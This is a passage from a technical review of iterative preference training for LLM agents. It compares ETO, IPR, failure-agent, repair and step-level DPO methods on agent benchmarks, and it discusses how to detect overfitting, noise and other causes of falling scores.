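Testing on fewer tasks, with more attempts at each, takes somewhat more computing in total. On WebShop, a developer can test on more of the spare instructions instead. ALFWorld has only 134 unseen chores, so each would need about 28 attempts. Repeated attempts help less when the real changes vary more between tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

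Some tests need a further adjustment:

- McNemar's test can't handle WebShop's partial credit, but a paired permutation test can. It randomly flips the sign of each task's score change many times and counts how often the average change is as large as the real one. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for both tests.
- Comparing every round with every other creates many chances for a false alarm. Five rounds give ten comparisons. The same software includes Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.
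- Tasks of the same type are not independent. ScienceWorld's 241 unseen tasks come from at most 28 types. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error on some language benchmarks.

The test also needs a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where no real difference exists. A developer can do the same by running an unchanged agent through the selection tasks twice. If the test often shows a decline between identical agents, it is too sensitive. The developer has to train the round again with a different random seed to learn whether a decline comes from the method or from one unlucky training run.

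### Causes that resemble overfitting

A prompt that differs between training and use can lower the score after any round. Tang's first version trained the agent without ToolGraph advice in its prompt but ran it with that advice, and the average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296, a drop of 5.3 points that is larger than the late declines in IPR. Tang blames the mismatch, but the next version also changed ToolGraph, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the mismatch's effect. An easy check is to run the agent with exactly the prompt from its training pairs and see whether the score recovers.

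Longer outputs can also lower an agent's score by using up its steps. The evidence that training increases length comes from 2024 work on chat models. In separate runs, Shen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on other models' answers and on its own. On one benchmark, its answers averaged 1,623 characters after training on other models' answers and 2,198 after training on its own, and repeated rounds increased the length further. They suspect that a model's own answers are too similar for DPO to separate cleanly.

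Longer answers can win higher marks from a judge in chat tests, but longer attempts make an agent with a step limit more likely to run out of steps. About half of Tang's telecom attempts hit the 50-step limit, nearly always before the agent had changed anything. Of the attempts that ended normally, 95% to 96% had every action correct. A low telecom score is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't know what to do. If a higher step limit restores a score that has fallen, the agent has become slower but kept the skill.

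Scores can also drop because the environment has changed, for example when a website alters its pages or a software update changes the scoring or the simulated customer. Rerunning the saved cloned agent reveals this because its weights haven't changed. If its score has also fallen, the latest round of training didn't cause that part of the drop.

### Diagnosis and stopping

The table matches patterns of readings to their likely causes. Except where noted, a fall in score means one larger than the noise. Most rows are inferences from how the loop works, and experiments on agents have tested few of them directly.

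| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Selection score falls while training score holds or rises; margin grows and chosen reward turns negative | Overfitting to the pairs |
| Selection score falls only on unseen task types | Overfitting to the training task types |
| Training and selection scores both fall; chosen reward is strongly negative | Training has damaged existing skills |
| Scores are flat; pairs are few, mostly from repeated tasks, with failures much like last round's | The supply of useful pairs has run out |
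| Selection score falls, but the agent gained nearly as many tasks as it lost | Noise |
| Score recovers with the training prompt | Prompt mismatch |
| Attempts are longer and more hit the step limit; score recovers with a higher limit | Growth in length |
| The saved cloned agent's score falls as well | Changed environment or scoring |

A stopping rule works best if the developer fixes it before seeing any scores:

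1. Choose the smallest fall worth detecting, and set the number of selection tasks and attempts to match.
2. Save the agent from every round, along with the cloned agent. The one with the highest selection score is the current best.
3. If the latest agent scores below the current best by more than noise can explain, check the prompt, the step limit and the environment. If none of them accounts for the fall, stop.
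4. Otherwise, stop after two rounds in a row without a new best.
5. Run the best agent on the final test tasks once, and report that score.

Waiting for two rounds is a judgement call, but IPR's results on WebShop support some patience, because most of its gains came after a flat second round. On ALFWorld, ETO peaked in round one, so following the rule would have meant running at most two extra rounds before returning to the first round's agent.

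## Generating more varied and harder failures

When Song and colleagues reported ETO's decline, they suggested that GPT-4 could counter it by constructing more diverse pairs as training goes on. They left the idea for future work and didn't specify whether GPT-4 should write new successes, which show the agent other solutions, or new failures, which show it other mistakes to avoid.

### The nearest test of the GPT-4 proposal

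The closest published experiment, in *ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds variety to the successes. It trains a Mistral-7B agent on ALFWorld and WebShop. When the agent fails a training task, it retries 40 times on ALFWorld or up to 20 times on WebShop. At each step of a retry, it has a 50% chance of taking a random action instead of its own. A random action has no reasoning behind it, so GPT-3.5 writes a thought that would justify it. The successful retries then join the agent's original failure in the training data.

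Their loss is simpler than DPO. It raises the log-probability of each success and lowers that of the failure by equal amounts. For *K* successes $s_k$ and one failure *f*, the direction of the update is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\sum_{k}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s_k) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s_k)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(f)\big]$$

The first sum trains the agent to imitate the successes, and the second contrasts each success with the failure. With one success, only the contrast remains, which Yang and colleagues expect to make training unstable. With four successes, imitation makes up three quarters of the weight on each success. Several different solutions to a task therefore make training more stable and add variety.

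Round 0 in the table is imitation only, and each later round trains on everything collected so far.

| Test | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unseen chores completed (%) | 86 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| WebShop, average reward | 72.4 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| WebShop, perfect purchases (%) | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 |

The scores level off but don't clearly fall. On ALFWorld, where ETO's score dropped below its starting point in round two, this agent improved for two rounds and then completed one or two fewer of the 134 chores. That fits Song and colleagues' idea, but the experiment also used a different loss, base model and way of handling old data, so any of these could explain the difference.

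The retries eased the shortage of successes. After one round of retries, the stored data contained a solution to 99% of the ALFWorld training chores. On WebShop, the share of training tasks with a perfect purchase rose from 40.0% to 73.9% over the three rounds. The share of test tasks with a perfect purchase rose by only 3.6 points, so most of what the agent found in training didn't carry over.

Yang and colleagues also trained a round-one WebShop agent on the same successes without the failures. It made perfect purchases on 45.6% of the 500 test tasks, compared with 49.0% for the agent trained on both, while their average rewards were almost equal. The failures may have helped the agent get the last details right, but the evidence is weak because each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points.

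### A second agent trained on failures

In *Co-Evolving Agents* (November 2025, revised February 2026), Jung and colleagues train a second agent to make the failures more varied and to produce hard negatives, which are failures that come close to success. They think ETO's failures are often so poor that comparing them with an expert trajectory teaches the agent little beyond copying the expert.

The idea of a separate model for bad examples is older. *MACPO* (2024) trained such models for chat alignment, but according to Jung and colleagues those models stayed frozen afterwards. Theirs keeps learning alongside the main agent:

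1. Clone the experts and start two agents from the result, a main agent and a failure agent.
2. Let both attempt every training task once, and collect the attempts that earn less than full reward.
3. Train the failure agent with DPO on pairs of failures. Each pair has one failure from each agent at the same task, and the one with the higher reward is the chosen side.
4. Train the main agent with DPO on three kinds of pairs: the expert over its own failure, the expert over the failure agent's failure, and the better of the two failures over the worse.
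5. Repeat with the updated agents, for three rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and five on InterCodeSQL.

Suppose the expert scores 1.0 on a task, the main agent 0.5 and the failure agent 0.75. ETO would get one preference pair from this task, while the new method gets three. In one of the three, the chosen trajectory is the failure agent's attempt, which the main agent has never imitated. This partly addresses ETO's problem of reusing the same expert trajectories in every round.

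The main agent's loss also includes a term for imitating the chosen side of each pair, with a tenth of the weight of the DPO term. Jung and colleagues switch this term off when both sides are failures, so the agent never directly imitates a failed attempt. They also scale down the expert pairs so that the pairs from each task have a combined weight of 1.

After cloning, the failure agent trains only on failures, learning to prefer those with higher rewards. In the lemon-growing task that the ETO agent failed, the failure agent dug up soil, filled the pots, planted the seeds and grew a lemon, then failed because it worded the final command wrongly. Comparing that attempt with an expert's shows the missing skill much more directly than comparing the ETO agent's attempt would.

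The method depends on graded rewards. In ALFWorld every failure scores zero, so no failure can rank above another and the failure agent would have nothing to train on. Jung and colleagues did not test ALFWorld, where ETO's performance started to decline earliest.

#### What the failure agent produced

The table compares the ETO agent's attempts with the failure agent's. Jung and colleagues count a failure as a hard negative if it scores above 0.6. The last column is calculated from their figures.

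| Environment | Agent | Successes (%) | Other failures (%) | Hard negatives (%) | Hard negatives as a share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ETO | 51.4 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 47 |
| | Failure agent | 39.6 | 35.4 | 25.0 | 41 |
| ScienceWorld | ETO | 75.3 | 19.3 | 5.4 | 22 |
| | Failure agent | 49.9 | 36.0 | 14.1 | 28 |
| InterCodeSQL | ETO | 58.7 | 37.7 | 3.2 | 8 |
| | Failure agent | 45.8 | 46.7 | 7.5 | 14 |

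On ScienceWorld's 1,483 training tasks, hard negatives rise from about 80 with ETO to about 210 with the failure agent. Much of the increase comes from failing more often. At ETO's rate of hard negatives per failure, 11% of the failure agent's attempts would have been hard negatives, but the actual share was 14.1%. On WebShop, hard negatives make up a smaller share of the failure agent's failures than of ETO's, so its typical failure was no harder. The method therefore reliably supplies more failures, but makes them harder in only two of the three environments.

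The larger number of pairs may itself matter. On ScienceWorld, the failure agent would add about 740 pairs to the roughly 370 in a round of ETO, not counting any pairs of two failures.

Jung and colleagues measured variety by embedding the failures and calculating the average distance between those from the same task. The failure agent's attempts were further apart on average than ETO's, and the distances varied more. These results appear only in plots, so the size of the difference is unclear.

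Some of the failures may actually be correct attempts. In one database example, the agent had to list reviewers who gave a film more than three stars. Jung and colleagues say its query returned the correct names, but it scored 0.75 and was used as a hard negative. In a ScienceWorld example, the agent apparently followed the whole instruction, but the environment didn't register success. The closer a failure is to success, the more its label depends on scoring details, and training against a correct attempt would teach the agent to avoid correct behavior.

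#### What it did for the main agent

| Test set | Llama-2-7B, ETO | Llama-2-7B, with failure agent | Qwen3-4B, ETO | Qwen3-4B, with failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.0 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 72.5 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 65.6 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 55.5 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
| InterCodeSQL | 49.4 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 69.1 |
| Published average | 58.3 | 64.1 | 59.5 | 66.3 |

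The published Llama-2-7B average with the failure agent is wrong. The four scores average 63.1, not 64.1, so the gain over ETO is 4.7 points instead of 5.8. The Qwen3-4B gain of nearly 7 points holds up. On Llama-2-13B, the method gained 4.2 points on WebShop, 1.9 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0.2 on unseen ones. It beat the ETO rerun in all eleven comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance, although several of the gains are about the size of the noise.

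A second agent also doubles the number of trained weights. As a control, Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained as in ETO, on expert trajectories and its own failures. The main agent then scored 62.8 on WebShop, about the same as ETO alone and 3.9 points below the full method. Adding a second agent doesn't seem to help by itself, but this is a single comparison on a small test.

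The imitation term probably doesn't explain the gain, since cutting its weight to a tenth of the usual value did not lower the WebShop score. No experiment separates the effects of the other two changes, the failure agent's attempts and the pairs made of two failures.

The comparison with earlier work is less favourable. Jung and colleagues reran ETO on Llama-2-7B and got much lower scores than Song and colleagues had published. Jung and colleagues' cloned agent was also weaker than Song and colleagues'.

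| Llama-2-7B | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent, original | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| Cloned agent, rerun | 59.2 | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| ETO, original | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| ETO, rerun | 63.0 | 65.6 | 55.5 |
| With failure agent | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 |

The original ETO scores are higher than the new method's on all three test sets. The fair comparison is with the rerun of ETO, because it has the same starting point as the new method. The results show that a failure agent improves a fairly weak ETO agent, but not whether it would improve a strong one.

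Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the agent to imitate its own successes, also beats the new method on seen ScienceWorld tasks, by 71.6 to 69.7. Jung and colleagues took the 71.6 from earlier work, so it benefits from the stronger cloned agent. Their ScienceWorld scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are wrong and match the ALFWorld scores in Song and colleagues' table. They list GPT-4 at 42.9 on seen tasks and 38.1 on unseen ones, but that table gives its ScienceWorld scores as 64.8 and 64.4.

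Jung and colleagues publish only final scores, which is the biggest gap in their evidence on repeated training. Without scores for each round, we can't tell whether the failure agent delays the decline, prevents it, or just raises scores in every round. Running both methods for five or more rounds from the same cloned agent would answer this.

### Repairing a few failures instead of sampling many answers

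Results from mathematics seem to contradict this. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that collecting a wide range of answers made repeated DPO worse, while using pairs whose chosen and rejected answers were very similar made it better. Their models write single solutions and don't act in an environment.

The usual method samples *N* answers to each problem and pairs a correct one with a random incorrect one. When Rao and colleagues did this with 16 answers on Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 21.5% after round one to 20.7% after round four. Their own method, PACE, started lower at 19.8% but rose to 22.2%, with 6,197 pairs on average instead of 16,241. It works as follows:

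1. The model writes two solutions to a problem.
2. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are right, the problem is dropped.
3. If both are wrong, the model receives one of its wrong solutions and the known answer, and writes a corrected solution.
4. A filter removes the final answer from the correction and has the model work it out again from the remaining reasoning. The correction survives only if the model reaches the right answer.
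5. The surviving correction becomes the chosen side, and the wrong solution it came from becomes the rejected side.

The filter guards against solutions that merely announce the answer the model was given. Without it, accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.0%.

The full results show that repair is only part of why PACE did better. Each score is the average percentage accuracy over the five tests.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
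|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 answers per problem | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 answers | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 answers | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 answers | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling two answers without repairing any gives 21.7%. Repair adds 0.5 points, which is within the reported uncertainty, so most of PACE's lead over sampling 16 answers comes from sampling fewer answers. On Qwen3-4B, more sampling helped, and PACE matched that result in about a fifth of the processing time.

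When Rao and colleagues trained every method on exactly 5,000 pairs, the number of answers sampled made almost no difference. Accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% for every setting and 21.9% for PACE. The harm from sampling 16 answers may therefore come partly from training on three times as many pairs.

#### Why rare successes can mislead

Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses. A mathematics checker usually looks only at the final answer, so it accepts wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right number. If the model solves a problem properly with probability $\alpha$, and the checker accepts a wrong solution with probability $\varepsilon$, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

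$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, about 5% of accepted solutions are wrong when the model solves the problem half the time, but 83% are wrong when it solves the problem one time in a hundred. Sampling more answers brings in more of these hard problems. For problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, human reviewers found faulty solutions among 28% of the accepted answers. For problems that needed five to eight attempts, they found them among 49%.

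This danger is probably smaller for agents whose rewards come from the environment, which may be why Yang and colleagues could use 40 retries per chore without a clear decline. But it remains when the reward measures only part of what matters.

#### What the repaired pairs add

The best evidence that the chosen and rejected solutions in a pair should be similar comes from changing the rejected one. When Rao and colleagues replaced each matching wrong solution with a random one, accuracy fell from 22.2% to 19.8%. It fell further, to 18.0%, when the model wrote its corrections from the known answer without seeing its mistake. Training the model to imitate the corrections, without any rejected solutions, gave only 11.0%, well below the untrained model's accuracy.

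Repair also helped more when the labels were unreliable. With a fifth of the known answers deliberately corrupted, the score from training on two answers per problem fell from 20.0% to 12.7% over four rounds, while PACE's score rose from 18.3% to 20.4%.

Correcting a failed attempt is harder for an agent than correcting a written mathematics solution, because the agent has to carry out the new plan to get new observations, such as a shop's responses on a shopping task. *AOI* (2026) trains a separate model to correct the failed attempts of agents that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems. The model turns these attempts into corrected plans, which guide later attempts. In many of the failures, the agent found the faulty component but applied the wrong fix.

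### Variety between pairs and similarity within them

Advice on rejected answers conflicts. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximize the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, while others look for minimal differences. But the results on failure agents and on repair are compatible because they concern different distances. Jung and colleagues measured how far failures were from one another, while Rao and colleagues measured how far each rejected solution was from its own chosen solution. Rao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

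A dataset can have both properties. For example, suppose a purchase involves four choices (product, colour, size and quantity), and we measure the distance between two purchases as the share of choices on which they differ. Each failure below gets exactly one choice wrong.

| Three failures at the same task | Average distance from the success | Average distance between failures |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the same wrong colour | 0.25 | 0 |
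| One wrong colour, one wrong size, one wrong quantity | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The sides of each pair are equally similar in both rows, but only the second row teaches the agent about three different mistakes. When a task has one stored success, two failures can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from it, so failures very close to the success can differ only a little from each other. This limit doesn't apply to pairs from different tasks.

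ETO's two lemon-growing failures have the opposite properties, being far from the expert's solution and nearly identical to each other.

Jung and colleagues call a negative hard if it has a high reward, while Rao and colleagues call it hard if it resembles the correct solution. In one WebShop task, the ETO agent bought a curtain in four steps and scored 0.50, while the failure agent compared several products over eight steps and scored 0.75. The longer attempt's reward is closer to that of a success, but its text may be no closer to the expert's.

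*DCRM* (2025) combines the two by dividing the difference in reward between the two sides of a pair by the difference in their text. The difference in text is the number of word-level edits needed to turn one side into the other, plus the gap between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives them. A pair scores well if a small change in the text makes a large difference to the reward. Replacing a failure with a reward of 0.50 with one that has a reward of 0.75 halves the reward gap to a perfect expert, so it improves the pair's score only if the difference in text shrinks by more than half.

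Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, built a mathematics dataset that mixes close and distant pairs. To make a close pair, the model changes about ten tokens in a step of one of its correct solutions, introducing a small error such as a miscalculation or a missing term. The distant pairs are ordinary pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. After one stage of training, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48.3% to 51.0%.

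DPO can lower the probability of the correct solution, especially when it closely resembles the incorrect one. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add a term that trains the model to imitate the correct solution, but only while the model gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. This condition avoids pushing the model to copy solutions that are already likely.

### Limits on what better failures can do

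Improving the failures may matter less than improving the successes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. It also argues that the choice of rejected response often has little effect once the chosen and rejected responses differ enough. This second claim is based on single responses, and the random-negative result in PACE is evidence against applying it everywhere. Still, a failure agent doesn't change the expert trajectories, so it can't give the main agent a better solution than the experts found.

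Generated failures can also have a recognisable style, which lets DPO tell chosen from rejected responses without learning the task. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, style alone can sometimes separate them almost perfectly. Using a wider range of models reduced the problem. In work on search engines, *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) reports that 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters of only generated text, and that training on generated negatives alone failed badly.

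Asking GPT-4 to write the failures would carry this risk. A failure agent cloned from the same model as the main agent should write more like the main agent, but the expert trajectories would still read differently, as they do in ETO. A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier on the wording of the thoughts, with the actions and rewards removed. If the classifier can identify the chosen trajectories on new tasks, DPO may be learning from the wording too.

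## Comparing single steps instead of whole trajectories

A preference pair can compare two actions at one point in a task instead of two complete attempts. Both sides then share the same history and differ only from that step on. ETO performed poorly with such pairs on WebShop. At the settings that gave 67.4 with whole trajectories, the agent trained on single steps scored 8.3, below the 17.9 that the same model scores with no agent training. With a tenth of the learning rate and beta raised from 0.1 to 0.5, it scored 62.8, still no better than the cloned agent's 63.1. A mixture of both kinds of pair scored 64.3.

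Later methods have made step comparisons work, mainly by finding better evidence of which action is worse.

### What a shared history changes

In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent must buy a men's small purple bike tank top for less than $50. An ETO agent and an IPR agent get the same results from the same search. The ETO agent opens the first result, which is a dress shirt, selects purple and small, and buys it, for a reward of 0. The IPR agent opens the tank top, selects the same color and size, and earns a reward of 1.

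The ETO agent made one bad choice, and selecting the right colour and size afterwards was sensible. If its attempt became the rejected side of a whole-trajectory pair, DPO would push against those selections too. A step-level pair starts when the search results appear and compares the two clicks. With $h$ for the shared history, $a_w$ for the better action and $a_l$ for the worse one, the margin is

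$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid h)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid h)}$$

The loss excludes everything before the click, so training can't penalise the search. If the preferred and rejected sequences both end at the click, training can't penalise the later selections either.

One task can also supply several pairs. If a failed attempt contains three mistakes, a developer can build a pair at each one. The developer can also start the agent from successive steps of the expert trajectory. ScienceWorld's 1,483 expert trajectories average 14.4 turns, which gives about 21,000 starting points. ETO gets about 370 pairs from the same tasks when the agent's success rate is 75%. Most starting points yield no pair, because the agent chooses well there. The extra pairs will probably come mainly from hard tasks, where the agent normally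 goes wrong early. Starting it from the expert's tenth step exposes mistakes that it never got far enough to make.

### Why ETO's version failed

In ETO's step-level variant, the agent receives the first steps of an expert trajectory, chooses the next action and finishes the task. If it earns a lower reward than the expert, the two actions form a preference pair, with the expert's action as chosen and the agent's as rejected. The ETO paper suggests that final rewards didn't measure the quality of a single action accurately enough.

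The comparison is also biased because each action is judged together with the steps that follow it, and the expert takes those steps in one trajectory while the agent takes them in the other. If the agent chooses as well as the expert but makes a mistake three steps later, DPO will train against the good choice.

Bad labels explain why the retuned agent gained nothing, but the collapse to 8.3 may have a second cause. With beta at 0.1, a pair keeps at least a tenth of its starting weight until its margin reaches about 30. Spread over a WebShop trajectory of about five actions, that margin is a change of about 6 per action. With a step-level pair, the whole 30 can fall on one action. Raising beta to 0.5 lowers that margin to about 6, which may partly explain why the retuned agent recovered.

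### Sampling several continuations

IPR also starts the agent from each expert step, but it judges both actions in the same way. A frozen copy of the cloned agent finishes the task five times after the expert's action and five times after the agent's. The average final reward is the estimated value of the action:

$$\hat{v}(h, a) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i$$

IPR builds a pair only if the agent's action is worth less than the expert's by more than a set threshold and the agent's attempt from that point also earns less than the expert trajectory. The threshold is 0.5 on ALFWorld, 0.1 on InterCodeSQL and 0.01 on WebShop.

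A calculation shows how much these conditions help. Suppose the agent's action is exactly as good as the expert's, each run from that point has a 70% chance of success, and the reward is all or nothing.

| Method | Chance that the equally good action becomes a rejected side |
|---|---|
| ETO's step-level variant | 30% |
| IPR with a threshold of 0.01 | 11% |
| IPR with a threshold of 0.5 | 1% |

The threshold matters a lot because, with only five runs each, two equally good actions often differ by one success. WebShop gives partial credit, so its real rate will differ from the 11% here.

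Xiong and colleagues checked the WebShop labels against a rule-based scorer that rates each page by the best purchase still possible from it. The labels matched the scorer on up to 82% of pairs. However, the check used a threshold of 0.35, far above the 0.01 used in training, so the labels in the training data were probably less accurate.

Removing the step-level pairs lowered IPR's scores by 3.3 to 4.9 points across the three environments, while removing its whole-trajectory pairs lowered them by only 1.1 to 2.3 points. On WebShop, IPR without step-level pairs scored 66.4, slightly below ETO's 67.4, so the step-level pairs seem to account for IPR's advantage over ETO there.

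The quality of the value estimates also seems to matter. Xiong and colleagues trained a model on 70,000 scored actions to predict an action's value without any further runs. The table gives average WebShop rewards.

| Source of step values | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ETO) | 67.4 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Trained prediction model | 68.9 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Five sampled runs | 71.3 | 72.2 | 72.0 |

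The differences within each column are small for a 200-task test, but the order is the same for all three models.

Sampling adds to IPR's training time. Xiong and colleagues say in one place that IPR takes three times as long to train as ETO, but elsewhere they report 5.3 hours for IPR and 2.5 for ETO, which is about twice as long.

#### How much of the attempt to compare

IPR's pairs run from the step in question to the end of the task, so in the tank top example, the rejected side would still include the selections of purple and small. *Skill or Skip?* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to use a stored skill, restricts the loss to the first few turns after the two branches separate. It mixes these pairs with whole-trajectory pairs.

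Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* that a single action can also be too short a unit. Getting an apple from a fridge means going to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple, and no single action shows the value of the whole sequence. Their method adds pairs that compare short groups of actions. In one version, GPT-4o divides each expert trajectory into subtasks, and the agent writes an alternative of the same length from the same starting point. The method then samples continuations after each group. Since there are fewer groups than single actions to compare, the same total number of runs allows more runs per comparison, which should make each estimate less noisy. Gao and colleagues collect all their data in a single exploration phase, so their results don't show what happens over repeated rounds.

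### Replacing an action and letting the agent finish

Critical Step Optimization (CSO), the method in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, starts from the agent's own failures instead of the expert's steps. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the developer keeps the failures.
2. At each step of a failure, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five other actions.
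3. Claude also scores the original action and the proposals from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one proposal scores above 0.65.
4. The method puts each high-scoring proposal in place of the original action, and the agent itself finishes the task from there.
5. If the agent now succeeds, the proposal and the original action form a pair. The agent then trains on these pairs with DPO.

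Letting the agent finish ensures that it can use the better action, whereas an expert trajectory may depend on later steps that the agent can't carry out.

However, the test runs check only the replacement actions and don't rerun the original to see whether it would fail again. If the agent had a 20% chance of succeeding from that point whatever it did, at least one of five replacements would appear to rescue the attempt 67% of the time. Claude's scores reduce this risk by excluding steps where the original action looks reasonable. Running the original action a few more times would be a more direct check.

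The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter agent on GAIA-Text-103, the 103 text-only questions from the GAIA research benchmark, and on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 difficult web-search questions.

| Training method | GAIA-Text-103 (%) | XBench-DeepSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 35.9 | 23 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 |

CSO answers about 14 more GAIA questions correctly than the cloned agent, a substantial relative gain of 37%. Its lead over IPR is only five questions, about one standard error. On XBench, CSO answers six more questions correctly than the cloned agent.

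CSO does this with only 671 pairs. Without Claude's scores to select the steps, it used 1,967 pairs and reached 48.5%. Without the test runs, it used 4,126 pairs and reached 43.6%. Confirming that a replacement leads to success therefore seems to matter much more than the scoring, which mainly saves work. According to the paper, CSO needs supervision on only 16% of trajectory steps. That figure matches 671 out of 4,126, the share of scored candidates that passed the test runs, so the share of all steps may be lower.

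About half of the gain depends on having a stronger model supply the better actions. When both actions in each pair came from the agent itself, the GAIA score was 42.7%. The stronger model doesn't have to be Claude. With the open model Qwen3-235B instead, the agent answered 56.4% of the easiest GAIA questions, compared with 61.5% with Claude and 46.2% after cloning. The difference between using Qwen and using Claude is two answers on a test of about 40 questions.

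The paper estimates that, beyond the agent's own attempts, a round of CSO uses about 168 million tokens and a round of ETO about 212 million. CSO's total covers scoring and test runs, but the breakdown doesn't list tokens for Claude's proposals, so the real saving is probably smaller than the difference of about 44 million.

### Matching a failure with an existing success

A developer who already has several attempts at each task can look for the point where a successful attempt and a failed one diverge. Jiaqiang Tang does this in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, using only a customer-service agent's own attempts, without further runs.

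The first method matches states. It summarises each point in a conversation by details such as the customer or order involved, the facts the agent has gathered and the goal still pending. Two points match if they share a customer or order and a goal, and their known facts overlap by at least 40%. If the agent acted differently at the two points, the action from the success becomes the chosen action and the action from the failure becomes the rejected one.

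If no states match, the second method compares the two conversations message by message from the start. It treats two messages as the same if they have the same speaker and the same first 50 characters. The pair begins at the first difference. Tang discards the pair if the two actions are nearly identical or if it conflicts with the benchmark's annotations.

State matching can find comparable decisions in conversations that began differently, but their histories then match only approximately. The pair uses the history from the success, while the rejected action comes from a conversation in which the agent may have known different facts. An action that is wrong in one history can be reasonable in the other.

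The method produced only 161 pairs because it needs both a success and a failure at the same task. It can't use tasks that the agent always fails, whereas ETO and IPR still have an expert trajectory for those tasks. It also can't directly correct the telecom attempts that ran out of steps, since no single wrong action explains those failures. For those, Tang suggests demonstrating when to stop gathering information. The gain from DPO was small and could be due to chance.

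### Cheaper ways to find the worse action

Reward Rising Optimization, the method in *RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reduces the number of actions that need scoring. It estimates the value of the agent's latest action by sampling continuations, as IPR does. It then tries possible next actions one at a time and stops at the first whose value is at least as high as that of the latest action. The best and worst actions tried become the chosen and rejected sides of a preference pair.

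The search can stop because an action's true value is the average value of what the agent does next:

$$v(a_{t-1}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h_t)\, v(a)$$

Some next action must be at least as good as this average. The agent needed fewer than two tries on average to find one, though the formula doesn't guarantee that the search will be quick. If the first action passes, the step gives no pair because there is nothing to compare that action with.

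The table shows average rewards for Gemma-2-2B, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 48.9 | 45.3 |
| ETO | 52.3 (1) | 47.1 (1) |
| IPR | 61.4 (4) | 52.4 (3) |
| Five actions at every step | 61.2 (5) | 54.7 (5) |
| Reward Rising Optimization | 62.9 (1.86) | 55.1 (1.64) |

The three step-level methods score about the same on WebShop, and all beat ETO by around nine points. Stopping early mainly saves compute.

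#### Comparing actions without running them

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) never runs the environment during training. At each expert step, the current agent proposes four actions. The method discards any that it can't parse or that are equivalent to the expert's action. It then uses the expert's action as the chosen side of a preference pair and the most probable remaining action as the rejected side.

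This assumes that any action different from the expert's is worse. That may be reasonable when a task calls for one particular database update, but a shopper can phrase a search in many ways and a household agent can often do its chores in a different order. In such tasks the method would train against good alternatives.

Chen and Yuille also try to prevent the agent from learning the format of an action instead of its content. They present the same decision in several formats, for example with renamed tools, and always give both sides of a pair the same format. Without this, a 2-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.0% on a tool-use benchmark, but from 85.5% to 76.6% on altered versions of the tasks.

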